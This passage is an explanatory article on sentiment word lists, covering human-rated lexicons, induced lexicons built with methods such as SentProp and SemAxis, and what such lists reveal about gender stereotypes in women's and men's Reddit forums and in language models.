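# Gender stereotypes in sentiment word lists built from online communities, and in language models

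## Word sentiment, word vectors and gendered online communities

In *Inducing Domain-Specific Sentiment Lexicons from Unlabeled Corpora*, Hamilton, Clark and colleagues (2016) computed sentiment scores for the word "soft" in several forums on the discussion site Reddit. The score was positive in r/TwoXChromosomes, a forum for women's perspectives and gender issues, and negative in r/sports. On the web page of their project, *SocialSent*, they note that "soft" often suggests warmth and cuddliness, but calling an ice hockey player soft is not a compliment.

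Psychologists call the pleasantness or unpleasantness of a word's meaning its valence. The idea goes back to the 1950s, when Charles Osgood and colleagues asked people to rate words on scales between opposites such as heavy and light or good and bad. Three dimensions stood out in the answers: how good, how strong and how active a thing is. Valence is the modern name for the first. A sentiment lexicon is a list of words with scores that estimate their valence, which a program can use to judge the tone of a text. A lexicon computed for a single forum also records which words its users treat as good or bad. For forums that address women or men, some of those scores may reflect gender stereotypes.

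### Lists rated by people

The older way to make a sentiment lexicon is to ask people to label words. An early example is the General Inquirer of 1966. The textbook chapter *Lexicons for Sentiment, Affect, and Connotation* counts 1,915 positive and 2,291 negative words in it. The General Inquirer sorts words into classes without rating their strength, so a mildly pleasant word and a rapturous one get the same label.

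Warriner, Kuperman and Brysbaert (2013), in *Norms of valence, arousal, and dominance for 13,915 English lemmas*, collected finer scores. They paid online workers to rate about 350 words each on a nine-point scale, according to how happy or unhappy each word made them feel (its valence). Every list opened with ten words that showed the raters the range to expect, from "jail" (1.91 in an earlier study) to "free" (8.25). Most words received 18 to 30 ratings, and a word's score is the average of its ratings. To check reliability, they split the ratings at random into two halves, averaged each half and correlated the two sets. The correlation for valence was 0.91, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

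People use rating scales differently, and some avoid the ends. To avoid this problem, Mohammad (2018), in *Obtaining Reliable Human Ratings of Valence, Arousal, and Dominance*, asked raters to compare words. Raters saw four words at a time and picked the most positive and the most negative. These two choices settle five of the six possible pairings. If A is the most positive and D the most negative, only the order of B and C is unknown. A word's score is the share of times raters picked it as most positive minus the share of times they picked it as most negative. A word picked as most positive in 30 of 48 judgements and most negative in 6 would score (30 − 6)/48 = 0.5. Mohammad then rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1. In the NRC-VAD lexicon, which covers about 20,000 words, "love" and "happy" have the top score of 1.000 and "nightmare" has 0.005. *NRC VAD Lexicon v2* (Mohammad, 2025)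 describes a second version with 55,001 entries, about 10,000 of them phrases. For the new entries, Mohammad used a seven-point rating scale instead and told raters to choose the answer that most English speakers would agree with.

These lists are reliable, but they do not measure quite the same thing. Across the 13,915 words they share, valence scores in the first NRC-VAD lexicon correlate at 0.81 with those of Warriner and colleagues, which Mohammad takes as a sign of marked differences. Warriner and colleagues asked people how a word made them feel, while the NRC-VAD survey asked them to compare words, so the different questions may explain some of the gap.

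A larger difficulty for studying forums is that a general list gives each word only one score. In the NRC-VAD lexicon, that score follows the word's most common sense. Mohammad warns that a specialised field may favour another sense, and advises users to change or delete the entry in that case. In *When is a Liability not a Liability?*, Loughran and McDonald (2009) compared the Harvard dictionary, a widely used general word list, with the annual reports that American companies filed between 1994 and 2008. They found that almost three-fourths of the words the dictionary marks as negative are not usually negative in a financial context. For example, "liability" sounds bad in ordinary talk but is a routine heading on a balance sheet.

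Online forums have the same problem, and their language is less well documented. Members coin words that no general list contains, give old words new senses and adopt insults as marks of pride. Hiring people to rate each forum's vocabulary would be slow and expensive, and Hamilton and colleagues point out that outside raters may not understand the language. They instead used induced lexicons, which are sentiment lexicons that a program computes from a body of text. The researcher sets the valence of a few seed words, such as "love" and "hate", and the program calculates the valence of other words from how the community uses them. Hamilton and colleagues' method, SentProp, spreads scores from the seed words across a network of similar words. They used it to produce a separate lexicon of up to 5,000 common words for each of the 250 largest forums on Reddit.

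### From neighbouring words to vectors

All this depends on a program being able to tell, from posts alone, that two words are similar. It does so by counting the words that appear near each occurrence of a word. Hamilton and colleagues used the four words on either side. Singh (2024), in the lecture slides *Natural Language Processing*, presents the counts as a table with one row and one column for each word in the vocabulary. Each cell holds the number of times the row word occurred near the column word. Each row is then a list of numbers, or a vector, that represents the word.

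A real table has thousands of columns, but two are enough to show the geometry. Suppose that a sports forum yields these (invented) counts:

| Word | Times near "blanket" | Times near "defence" |
|---|---|---|
| soft | 2 | 6 |
| lazy | 1 | 3 |
| cuddly | 6 | 2 |

Each word is now an arrow on a sheet of paper. "Soft" goes 2 steps across and 6 up, "lazy" goes 1 across and 3 up, and "cuddly" goes 6 across and 2 up. The arrows for "soft" and "lazy" point in the same direction, while the arrow for "cuddly" points in a different one. The arrow for "soft" is twice as long as the arrow for "lazy" because "soft" is twice as frequent.

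Cosine similarity turns this into a number. Multiply the two vectors entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of both arrows:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂) / (|a| × |b|)

For "soft" and "lazy", the sum of products is 2×1 + 6×3 = 20, and the lengths √40 and √10 also multiply to 20, so the cosine is 1. For "soft" and "cuddly", the sum is 2×6 + 6×2 = 24 and the lengths multiply to 40, so the cosine is 0.6, an angle of about 53 degrees. Without the division, "cuddly" (24) would look closer to "soft" than "lazy" (20) does, because it occurs more often. With counts, a cosine of 1 means that two words have the same neighbours in the same proportions, and 0 means that they have no neighbours in common.

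In a forum for toy animals, "soft" might have the counts 6 and 2, while the other two rows stay the same. Its cosine with "cuddly" would then rise to 1, and its cosine with "lazy" would fall to 0.6. Because the same word can have different vectors in different forums, researchers compute a separate set of vectors for each forum.

Raw counts make poor vectors because common words dominate every row and most other cells are zero. Hamilton and colleagues therefore replaced each count with a value based on pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict. They then compressed each row to 300 numbers. Each compressed row is a word embedding, a vector that a program learns from the contexts in which a word occurs. Readers can rarely interpret its individual numbers, so the useful information is which other embeddings lie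 nearby.

Words of opposite valence can end up close together because they appear in similar contexts, as when people write about good and bad referees in much the same sentences. Even so, a word's neighbours can predict its valence fairly well. Warriner and colleagues report a test by Bestgen and Vincze, who estimated the valence of words from the human ratings of their 30 nearest neighbours. These estimates had a correlation of 0.71 with people's ratings of the words themselves, compared with 0.81 between the two human-rated lists above. The word sets differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that computed scores can come fairly close to human ones. However, Bestgen and Vincze started with about a thousand rated words, while an induced lexicon for a forum typically starts with twenty.

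### Gendered communities

Reddit consists of thousands of subreddits, which are forums devoted to one topic or group and named in the form r/name. Lucy and Mendelsohn (2018), in *Using Sentiment Induction to Understand Variation in Gendered Online Communities*, took 400 large subreddits and picked out nine whose names are plainly about gender. Five address women: r/askwomen, r/actuallesbians, r/femalefashionadvice, r/trollxchromosomes (jokes and memes) and r/xxfitness, which also welcomes non-binary people. The other four address men: r/askmen, r/askgaybros, r/malefashionadvice and r/mensrights.

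A gendered community, in this sense, is a forum addressed to women or to men, whatever the gender of its individual users. The definition doesn't depend on users' gender because the forums are open to everyone, and men post questions in r/askwomen, as they are meant to. It also excludes forums that are gendered only in practice. Lucy and Mendelsohn suspect that r/weddingplanning and r/makeupaddiction have mostly female users, but neither name refers to women.

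Researchers who study gender and language ask at least three different questions about such text, and it is easy to mistake evidence on one for evidence on another.

To study how women and men write, a researcher must know or guess the gender of each post's writer. In *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing*, Stańczak and Augenstein (2021) describe the usual method, guessing from first names, as imprecise because a name like Andrea is a man's in Italian and a woman's in English. It also leaves out non-binary people. Reddit users mostly go by pseudonyms, which makes even this guess difficult.

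The words that appear near terms such as "she", "women" or "husband" show how a community writes about women and men. A forum of men can provide as much of this evidence as a forum of women.

An induced lexicon shows which words a community likes or dislikes, and many of these words have nothing to do with gender. If "soft" has a positive score in r/femalefashionadvice, the members may be talking about jumpers. The score does not show whether women use the word more than men do, or whether anyone in the forum thinks women are soft.

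Rating studies give little support to the idea that the lexicons of women's and men's forums differ because women and men feel differently about words. Warriner and colleagues found fewer than 100 words, out of 13,915, whose valence ratings differed between women and men at the 1% significance level. Chance alone would produce about 140. The differences that did appear were mostly among words for sex, violence and other taboo subjects, which men tended to rate higher, and that pattern is probably real. With about twenty raters per word, the study could easily have missed small differences, but *Mexican Spanish adaptation for the Affective Norms for English Words (ANEW)* also found close agreement in a larger sample, with a correlation of 0.94 between the valence ratings of 561 women and 192 men. So if "soft" has opposite sentiment in r/TwoXChromosomes and r/sports, the more likely causes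 are what the two forums discuss and how they use the word.

### Stereotypes and attitudes

A stereotype is a generalised belief about what the members of a group are like, while a negative attitude is a dislike of the group. The two often occur together, but a person can hold either without the other, and a sentiment score is at best indirect evidence of either. For example, the word "men" has a more negative score in r/mensrights than in any of the other eight forums, but Lucy and Mendelsohn do not conclude that the members dislike men. The members write about men mainly as victims of injustice, so the word appears among words for bad things. Mohammad's general rule is that a lexicon alone can support claims about how words are used, but claims about the people who use them need further information.

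Stereotypes can also be favourable. Stańczak and Augenstein draw on a theory from social psychology that distinguishes hostile sexism, which is openly negative, from benevolent sexism, which sincerely admires women but still confines them to a role. In their example, a body of text links "attractive" closely to women and, as a result, links "professional" to them less closely, which may disadvantage women even though "attractive" is a compliment. They also cite work by Dardenne and colleagues, which found that benevolent sexism affected women's performance on cognitive tasks more strongly than hostile sexism did.

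Valence is badly suited to detecting condescension. Social psychologists describe stereotypes along two main dimensions, warmth (friendliness and trustworthiness) and competence (ability and power). According to Mohammad, warmth is a primary component of valence, while competence corresponds to dominance, which the NRC-VAD lexicon scores separately. The two can differ, as with a flower petal, which is pleasant but weak, or a tyrant, who is unpleasant but strong. If a forum described women as sweet and helpless, a valence lexicon would therefore score the words as mostly positive, and the scores would barely reflect the condescension.

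### From posts to language models

To produce sentiment scores from a forum, a program counts which words occur near each other in people's posts, turns the counts into vectors, and computes scores from the vectors and the seed words. The posts already give a skewed picture of the world, because people do not mention things in proportion to how often they happen, or even to how often they believe they happen. Stańczak and Augenstein call this reporting bias. For example, a forum where people seek advice about bad boyfriends will contain few accounts of good, uneventful relationships.

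Language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, train on text, including large amounts from the web, rather than on the finished lexicon. They too learn vectors for words from the contexts in which the words occur. A writing habit that raises or lowers a word's score in an induced lexicon can therefore also affect a language model, if enough of the training text shares it. Stańczak and Augenstein conclude from earlier studies that gender bias passes from source text into word embeddings and language models, and that the resulting systems may amplify it.

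## How a community's word list is computed from its text

The simplest way to score a forum's words, which needs no vectors, is to count how often each word occurs near positive seed words and how often near negative ones, and compare the two. Turney and Littman, in *Measuring Praise and Criticism* (2003), based this method on the assumption that a word's valence tends to match that of its neighbours. They used seven positive seeds (good, nice, excellent, positive, fortunate, correct, superior) and seven negative ones (bad, nasty, poor, negative, unfortunate, wrong, inferior), chosen because their valence hardly depends on context.

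### Counting words near the seeds

The comparison uses PMI, which for two words a and b is

PMI(a, b) = log₂ [ p(a and b) / (p(a) × p(b)) ]

The numerator is the probability that the two words occur near each other, and the denominator is what that probability would be if they occurred independently. If two words occur together eight times as often as expected by chance, their PMI is log₂(8) = 3. If they occur together half as often as expected by chance, their PMI is −1.

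A word's score is its PMI with the positive seeds minus its PMI with the negative seeds. Turney and Littman's main version computes a PMI for every seed separately and adds them up. A shorter version, from their earlier report *Unsupervised Learning of Semantic Orientation from a Hundred-Billion-Word Corpus* (Turney and Littman, 2002), treats each set of seeds as if it were a single word. The frequency of the scored word and the size of the corpus then cancel out, which leaves

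score(w) = log₂ [ (near(w, P) × count(N)) / (near(w, N) × count(P)) ]

Here near(w, P) is the number of times the word occurs near a positive seed, count(P) is the number of times positive seeds occur at all, and N stands for the negative seeds. The following counts for two forums are invented:

| | Forum A | Forum B |
|---|---|---|
| Positive seeds, all occurrences | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Negative seeds, all occurrences | 8,000 | 8,000 |
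| "soft" near a positive seed | 60 | 15 |
| "soft" near a negative seed | 12 | 48 |

In forum A the fraction is (60 × 8,000) / (12 × 10,000) = 4, so "soft" scores log₂(4) = +2. In forum B it is (15 × 8,000) / (48 × 10,000) = 0.25, so "soft" scores log₂(0.25) = −2. The fraction corrects for the seed totals because positive seeds are more common in both forums, so any word will occur near them somewhat more often. In forum A "soft" occurs near positive seeds five times as often as near negative ones, and the correction reduces this ratio to 4.

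Rare words are a problem for this formula. If a word never occurs near a negative seed, the formula would divide by zero, so Turney and Littman added 0.01 to each count. A word that occurs once near a positive seed in forum A and never near a negative one then has a fraction of (1.01 × 8,000) / (0.01 × 10,000) = 80.8 and a score of about +6.3. A single coincidence makes it look far more positive than "soft", whose score is based on 72 occurrences.

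With enough text, such accidents matter less. Turney and Littman took their counts from the search engine AltaVista, which covered roughly a hundred billion words of English web pages and could find pages where two words appeared within ten words of each other. They tested the method on 3,596 words from the General Inquirer, and it gave 82.8% of them a score with the correct sign. Among the half with the strongest scores, 95.5% had the correct sign.

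Accuracy fell to 76.1% with two billion words of text and to 61.3% with ten million. Calling every word negative would have been right 55% of the time. Strong scores also stopped indicating reliability. In the smallest corpus, the method was right on only 47.3% of the half of the words with the strongest scores. The shorter formula was somewhat worse than the main one on the hundred billion words (79.7%) but no worse on the ten million (62.3%), so the choice matters little for a small corpus.

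This is a problem for studying forums, since few have billions of words. In ten million words, an ordinary word seldom occurs within a few words of any seed. Turney and Littman also tried a method that compares the contexts of two words, so the words can count as similar even if they never occur together. Among the quarter of words with the strongest scores, this method classified 82.0% correctly on the ten-million-word corpus, compared with 68.7% for PMI. SentProp also compares contexts, and Hamilton and colleagues designed it for collections of about ten million words.

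### From counts to vectors

SentProp starts by turning the forum's counts of neighbouring words, taken four words to either side, into a table of PMI values. Hamilton and colleagues replace every negative value with zero:

PPMI(a, b) = max(PMI(a, b), 0)

Positive PMI replaces negative PMI values with 0. If "soft" occurs near "blanket" eight times as often as chance predicts, the cell holds log₂(8) = 3, and if it occurs near "defence" half as often as chance predicts, the cell holds 0 instead of −1. Negative values are hard to estimate from a small corpus. Most pairs of words never occur together, usually because the corpus is too small, and their PMI would be minus infinity.

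PMI also has the opposite weakness, because a rare word that happens to appear once near "soft" can get a very high value. To reduce this effect, Hamilton and colleagues raise each context word's frequency to the power 0.75 before computing its probability. A context word that is 10,000 times rarer than another then counts as only 1,000 times rarer, which lowers its PMI values.

The next step is to compress the table by singular value decomposition, which approximates a large table M as a product of three smaller ones:

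M ≈ U Σ Vᵀ

U has one row for each word and 300 columns, V has the same layout for the context words, and Σ holds 300 numbers that show how much each column contributes. The columns capture groups of context words that tend to occur near the same words. For example, if words that occur near "blanket" also tend to occur near "pillow" and "duvet", one column can represent all three. "Soft" and "fluffy" can then have similar rows in U even if one occurs only near "blanket" and the other only near "pillow", which helps when text is scarce.

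Hamilton and colleagues use the rows of U as word vectors and drop Σ, which gives all 300 columns equal weight. Earlier research found that dropping Σ makes the vectors much better.

Vectors for rare words are still poor, because a few occurrences don't show clearly how people use a word. For this reason, Rothe, Ebert and Schütze (2016) trained the rival method in *Ultradense Word Embeddings by Orthogonal Transformation* only on words among the 80,000 most frequent. Hamilton and colleagues reduce the problem by using only the 5,000 most common words in each forum, excluding words like "the" and "of", but in a small forum the 5,000th word may still be rare.

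A word with several senses also gets only one vector. If a forum discussed sport and toy animals equally, the invented counts for "soft" in the previous section would add up to 8 near "blanket" and 8 near "defence". The vector for "soft" would then be equally close to "cuddly" and "lazy", with a cosine of 0.89 to each, and a score computed from it could be neutral even if nobody in the forum used the word neutrally.

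Separating a word's senses would not always solve the problem. Turney and Littman point out that "unpredictable" means the same thing in "unpredictable steering" and "unpredictable plot", but it is a complaint about a car and can be praise for a film.

### From vectors to a network

SentProp then links each word to its k nearest neighbours, the k words whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to its own. Each link between words i and j gets the weight

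Eᵢⱼ = arccos(−cos(wᵢ, wⱼ))

The arccosine turns a cosine back into an angle, and the minus sign gives similar words larger weights. Two vectors that point the same way have cosine 1 and weight arccos(−1) = π, or about 3.14. At a cosine of 0.6, like that of "soft" and "cuddly" in the sports forum, the weight is 2.21, and at a cosine of 0 it is 1.57. The weights of a word's links therefore differ fairly little. The choice of the k neighbours matters more, because words without a link have no direct influence on each other.

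SentProp treats every link between two words as evidence that they have similar valence. This is a problem because antonyms such as "best" and "worst" occur in similar contexts, so they may well become neighbours.

### Walking from the seeds

Valence comes from the seed words. For all 250 Reddit forums, Hamilton and colleagues used the same twenty seeds they had chosen for Twitter. They had picked these by hand as words that depend little on context. The positive seeds were love, loved, loves, awesome, nice, amazing, best, fantastic, correct and happy. The negative seeds were hate, hated, hates, terrible, nasty, awful, worst, horrible, wrong and sad.

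Imagine someone who starts at one of the positive seeds and wanders through the network, usually moving along a link to a neighbouring word but sometimes jumping back to a seed. Words close to the positive seeds get many visits and distant ones get few. SentProp computes this for all words at once by repeating one formula until the numbers stop changing:

p(t+1) = βTp(t) + (1 − β)s

The vector p(t) holds every word's score after t steps. The vector s holds 1/10 for each of the ten seeds and 0 for every other word. T is the table of link weights after a correction described below. At each step, a word's new score is β times the sum of its neighbours' scores, weighted by T, plus 1 − β times its value in s, so only seeds receive the second amount. The program runs the calculation twice, once from the positive seeds and once from the negative ones.

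The correction stops words with many links from collecting high scores for that reason alone. Zhou, Bousquet and colleagues, in *Learning with Local and Global Consistency* (2004), from whom Hamilton and colleagues took the method, divide each weight by the square roots of the two words' total weights:

T = D^(−1/2) E D^(−1/2)

D holds each word's total weight. The usual formula divides the weight of each link by the square roots of the two words' total weights. Hamilton and colleagues' paper prints both exponents as +1/2, which would multiply by the square roots. This is almost certainly a misprint, because the scores would not converge. If two words are linked only to each other, with weight 3, the usual formula gives 3 / (√3 × √3) = 1, while the printed one gives 3 × √3 × √3 = 9. With β = 0.5, the printed formula would make the part of the scores that comes from neighbours grow 4.5-fold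 at every step. Zhou and colleagues prove that with exponents of −1/2 the scores always converge, and that the result doesn't depend on the starting scores.

A network of four words shows how it works. Suppose that in a sports forum "best" is linked to "tough", "tough" to "soft", and "soft" to "worst", all with equal weights. "Best" is the only positive seed, "worst" the only negative one, and β is 0.5. The scores settle at these values:

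| Word | Score from "best" | Score from "worst" | Positive share |
|---|---|---|---|
| best | 0.578 | 0.022 | 0.96 |
| tough | 0.220 | 0.063 | 0.78 |
| soft | 0.063 | 0.220 | 0.22 |
| worst | 0.022 | 0.578 | 0.04 |

The last column is the score from the positive seed divided by the sum of both scores. "Soft" scores as negative because it is one link from "worst" and two from "best". It still receives some positive score from "best" through its antonym "tough", which it is linked to because both words describe players in similar sentences.

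If "best" and "worst" were also neighbours, each seed would pass some of its score directly to the other. The positive share of "tough" would fall from 0.78 to 0.67, and that of "soft" would rise from 0.22 to 0.33. Links between antonyms therefore push scores towards 0.5, and in a larger network they can move a word to the wrong side of it.

The shares also depend on β. At β = 0.9, where neighbours count for more and seeds for less, the share for "soft" in the original four-word network would be 0.43. Hamilton and colleagues don't state the values of β or k in their paper, so anyone reproducing a list would have to look for them in the code.

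### From walks to scores

For each word, SentProp combines the results of the two walks in the same way as the table above:

score(w) = pP(w) / (pP(w) + pN(w))

Here pP is the word's score from the positive seeds and pN is its score from the negative seeds. The program then standardises the scores within the forum by subtracting the forum's average and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. A word with a final score of −1 is one standard deviation below the average word on that forum's list.

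This makes lists from different forums easier to compare, but a score of zero then means the forum's average, which may not be neutral. In a forum where most common words are about illness or injustice, a neutral word such as "table" could get a positive score because it is less negative than the rest. A word that scores +1 in one forum and 0 in another is more positive relative to the other words in the first forum, but its absolute valence may be the same in both.

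Hamilton and colleagues repeat the walks 50 times to estimate how much the scores depend on the choice of seeds. Each time, they use a random 7 of the 10 positive seeds and 7 of the 10 negative ones. They then report the standard deviation of each word's 50 scores. An average of −0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.6 is too uncertain to show that the forum uses a word negatively.

A small standard deviation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the repeats change the seeds but keep the same posts and the same network, so they don't reveal errors in a word's vector. They also test the seeds only weakly. Three of the ten positive seeds are forms of "love", and only one of the 120 ways to leave out three seeds removes them all. The same is true of "hate" among the negative seeds. If a forum used "love" unusually, almost every repeat would have the same fault, and the scores would still be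 similar.

Such faults are likely in at least some of 250 forums. "Nasty" is a negative seed, but in baseball a nasty pitch is one that the batter can hardly hit, and fans mean it as praise. "Correct" and "wrong" may be routine labels for answers in a homework forum. For financial documents, Hamilton and colleagues chose different seeds, such as "profit" and "litigation". Choosing seeds for each forum would introduce the researcher's own idea of what its members value, and differences between the lists could come from the seeds instead of the posts.

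### Rival methods: Densifier and SemAxis

SentProp spreads valence from each word to its neighbours in the vector space. Two other methods find a single line through the whole space that runs from negative to positive, and score each word by its position along that line.

Densifier, the method of Rothe and colleagues, finds the line by rotating the space. A rotation changes the numbers in every vector but keeps all the distances and angles between words. Densifier looks for a rotation after which the first number in each vector represents the word's sentiment, and that number becomes the word's score when training ends. It starts from words that people have labelled positive or negative. It adjusts the rotation so that the first numbers differ as much as possible between words with opposite labels and as little as possible between words with the same label. Each adjustment distorts the space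 slightly, so the program replaces the result with the nearest true rotation before continuing.

The method can score words quite unlike those in its training list. Rothe and colleagues found "#blessed" and "#happy" among the ten most positive words on Twitter, although their training list contained no hashtags. The same ten words include "foundation", "provide" and "offers", which don't usually express praise. Perhaps organisations use them in promotional posts full of positive words. Any method that scores words by their contexts can make this mistake, so in a forum a word could get a good or bad score because of the topics it comes up in.

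SemAxis is simpler. An, Kwak and Ahn (2018), in *SemAxis*, average the vectors of the positive seeds, average those of the negative seeds, and subtract:

axis = average(positive seeds) − average(negative seeds)

A word's score is the cosine between its vector and this axis. Suppose that, in the invented counts near "blanket" and "defence", the positive seeds average (4, 1) and the negative seeds average (1, 4). The axis is then (3, −3). In the sports forum, "soft" has the vector (2, 6), so its score is (2×3 − 6×3) / (√40 × √18) = −0.45. In the toy forum, its vector is (6, 2), so with the same axis it would score +0.45.

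With only one seed at each end, the result depends heavily on the pair. An and colleagues scored 92.4 with "good" and "bad" but 67.2 with "happy" and "evil" on a test, explained below, where guessing would score 50 and a perfect list 100. The textbook chapter *Lexicons for Sentiment, Affect, and Connotation* describes two strategies, picking a different small set of seeds for each kind of text or starting from one large general list and letting the method adjust it. It cites Hellrich and colleagues' study of historical texts, in which the large list worked better.

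### How well the scores match human ratings

Hamilton and colleagues tested SentProp by using it to reproduce word lists made by hand. Their main measure was AUC (area under the curve), the per cent chance that a randomly chosen positive word gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 50 and a perfect list gives 100.

For general English, the target list was the General Inquirer. One test used word vectors built from about 20 million words of American text from the 2000s, and another used vectors built from about 100 billion words of news. For finance, the target was a list made by Loughran and McDonald, and the vectors came from about 20 million words of company filings.

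| Target list | Text behind the vectors | SentProp | Densifier | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General English | 20 million words | 83.8 | 77.4 | 70.6 |
| Finance | 20 million words | 91.6 | 80.2 | 86.1 |
| Twitter | over 1 billion words | 86.0 | 90.1 | – |
| General English | 100 billion words | 90.6 | 93.3 | – |

(PMI needs the original text, so Hamilton and colleagues could not test it with ready-made vectors.)

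SentProp did best with small corpora and Densifier with very large ones, possibly because a small corpus gives noisy vectors. Noise makes it hard to find a single line from negative to positive, but a word's nearest neighbours may still be roughly right. Hamilton and colleagues note that Densifier was designed for large corpora and many labelled words. Its inventors recommend a few hundred labelled words, but these tests used only about twenty seeds.

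AUC is a fairly easy test, since it leaves out neutral words and measures only whether positive words tend to score above negative ones. To see whether the scores also captured finer differences, Hamilton and colleagues compared their order with the ratings of Warriner and colleagues, using Kendall's τ. This measure is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of words and 0 if they agree on only half. With the 20-million-word corpus, SentProp's τ was 0.28, so it put about 64% of pairs in the same order as the human raters, compared with 58% for PMI. Even with 100 billion words of news, SentProp matched the raters on only 72% of pairs. Words with strongly positive or strongly negative scores are therefore reasonable to look at, but small differences between two words' scores mean little.

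Sorting words into positive, neutral and negative was harder still. With the small corpus, SentProp got an F1 score of 53.0 out of 100, compared with 24.3 for giving every word the most common label. The F1 score penalises both missed words and false alarms. Hamilton and colleagues also helped SentProp by giving it the share of words in each class, which nobody knows for a new forum.

The results depend on both the vectors and the method that spreads the scores. In preliminary experiments, Hamilton and colleagues replaced their vectors with ones from word2vec, a program that learns embeddings by predicting which words occur near each other. With word2vec's default settings, SentProp's performance dropped by more than 40% on every measure, and Densifier's by more than 10%. They suspect other settings might have worked better, but add that vectors from singular value decomposition usually do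 better on small corpora. An older method by Velikovich and colleagues, which also spreads scores through a network but uses raw counts instead of embeddings, got an AUC of 52.7 on the 20-million-word corpus, little better than guessing.

An and colleagues later repeated the tests with large corpora and reported that SemAxis did better than Densifier and SentProp. On general English, SemAxis had an AUC of 92.2, compared with 91.0 for Densifier and 88.4 for SentProp. They ran Hamilton and colleagues' code unchanged, but Densifier and SentProp both scored about two points lower than in the original paper. Densifier's original score of 93.3 is higher than SemAxis's 92.2. The three methods are probably about equally good when text is plentiful, and SemAxis takes the least work.

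The small-corpus results matter more for a forum, but An and colleagues did not run that comparison. They suggest training vectors on a large general corpus first, then continuing on the forum's posts. Too little extra training leaves the general meanings in place, and too much ruins the good general vectors, so they check for both problems and stop when the scores barely change. This makes stereotypes harder to study, because some of what the list shows may come from the general corpus. SentProp's vectors for Reddit come only from the forum.

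None of these tests used Reddit. None of the 250 forums had a list of human ratings to compare with, so the accuracy of their lexicons is unknown. The nearest comparison is the 20-million-word test on general English, but its text came from a balanced mix of genres, while a forum's text may cover only one topic and contain a lot of slang and sarcasm.

### Word lists and large language models

A researcher today could also skip the network and ask a large language model how positive a word is in a sample of a forum's posts. The advantage over a single vector per word is that the model can score each use based on the sentence it appears in. "Soft" could get one score in posts about jumpers and another in posts about players.

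Evidence from related tasks is mixed. *When Certainty Is an Artifact* (2026) applied a keyword list and a language model to the same texts and found systematic errors in the list's results. However, it measured writers' stance rather than valence, and a keyword list is cruder than a lexicon computed for one community. On the other hand, *An overview of model uncertainty and variability in LLM-based sentiment analysis* (2025) reports that language models often misread expressions from specialised fields and can give different answers for inputs with similar meanings, and it recommends combining them with lexicons. That review is from April 2025, and newer models may well make fewer of these mistakes.

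Even a better language model's ratings would depend on its training data as well as the posts it is given. If it rated "emotional" as negative in a women's forum, a researcher could not easily tell whether members use the word that way or whether the model had learned the association elsewhere. With SentProp, the researcher can look up the word's neighbours in the network and read the posts where they occur.

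Word lists can also help to study language models. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) used words with valence above 0.8 or below 0.2 in the NRC-VAD lexicon to find a sentiment direction in three small open models. A sentiment direction is a line in a model's vector space along which text moves from negative to positive, much like the axis in SemAxis. Unlike in SemAxis, a language model's vector for a word such as "soft" changes with the sentence the word is in.

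## What the lists from gendered subreddits show

Hamilton and colleagues built the lexicons for their 250 subreddits from all the comments posted there in 2014, excluding those from bots and deleted accounts. "Crazy" and "insane" are negative in r/TwoXChromosomes and positive in r/sports, and "soft" also differs in sentiment between the two.

Hamilton and colleagues don't explain the reversal, but sports fans often praise a catch or a comeback by calling it "insane". In a forum about relationships, the word more often describes somebody's behaviour. If that is the reason, a woman who posts in both forums could easily use the word in both senses.

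### Rival forums with similar lists

To see how much lists differ in general, Hamilton and colleagues drew 1,000 random pairs of forums that had at least half their words in common. They computed Kendall's τ over only the quarter of the shared words with the strongest sentiment, because the scores of words with weak sentiment are mostly noise. Some pairs, such as r/sports and r/hockey, had very similar lists, but many showed little correlation.

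Unexpectedly, the list from r/TwoXChromosomes was more similar to the one from r/TheRedPill than to the one from r/sports. r/TheRedPill belongs to the "manosphere", which *Discovering and Categorising Language Biases in Reddit* (2020) describes as a loose collection of misogynist movements and communities. Members of r/TheRedPill and r/TwoXChromosomes often attack each other, and in both forums the other's name appears beside profanity far more often than chance would predict. τ between their lists was 0.58, meaning that they put about 79% of word pairs in the same order. τ between r/TwoXChromosomes and r/sports was 0.41, or just over 70% of pairs in the same order.

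This makes sense if a word list depends more on what a forum discusses than on which side its members take. Both hostile forums discuss dating, sex and relations between women and men, so many words probably have the same sense in both. But members of forums with similar lists can still hold different opinions. For example, "cheating" could have a strongly negative score in both lists even if members of one forum blamed men for it and members of the other blamed women.

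A disagreement only about gender would also barely lower the correlation. Suppose two lists share 2,500 words, so the strongest quarter contains 625, and the two forums rank twenty words about gender in that quarter quite differently. Only about 6% of the possible pairs among the 625 words include any of the twenty, so τ could remain high. Hamilton and colleagues also picked these two comparisons from about 31,000 possible pairs of forums, and they give no margin of error for either. They conclude only that communities in conflict may have more similar sentiment than unrelated communities.

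### Nine forums compared in three ways

Lucy and Mendelsohn studied gender directly. They started with subreddits that had at least 50,000 subscribers and removed about 50 that Reddit had automatically added to new users' subscriptions. They then collected comments from May 2016 to April 2017 from the 400 largest that remained. Most of these subreddits had between 10 and 100 million words, about the size SentProp is meant for. The nine gendered subreddits, five for women and four for men, come from this set.

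They described each forum in three ways: by its text, by its users and by its sentiment. The text description is a vector with one entry for each word:

weight = (1 + log tf) × log(N / df)

Here tf is the number of times the word appears in the forum, N is the number of forums (400) and df is the number of forums in which the word appears. With natural logarithms, a word that appears in only 20 forums has a second factor of log(20), or about 3.0. A word that appears in 380 has a second factor of about 0.05, so it gets almost no weight. The user description applies the same formula to people, replacing the word count with the number of comments a person wrote in the forum. Lucy and Mendelsohn compressed both kinds of vector to 100 numbers.

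For sentiment, they ran SentProp with the twenty seed words that Hamilton and colleagues had used, β = 0.9 and 25 neighbours for each word. Changing β or the number of neighbours made little difference. In r/xxfitness, the scores correlated at 0.92 with those from 15 neighbours and at 0.97 with those from 35. Lowering β to 0.5 narrowed the range of scores from about ±3 to about ±2, but the most extreme words stayed the same.

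### The most positive and negative words

Lucy and Mendelsohn list the most positive and most negative words, apart from the seeds, for four of the forums:

| Forum | Most positive | Most negative |
|---|---|---|
| r/trollxchromosomes | lovely, gorgeous, beautiful, wonderful, congratulations, fabulous, congrats, yay, d, lt3 | infections, yeast, pain, dealing, mess, horrific, painful, minor, uti, infection |
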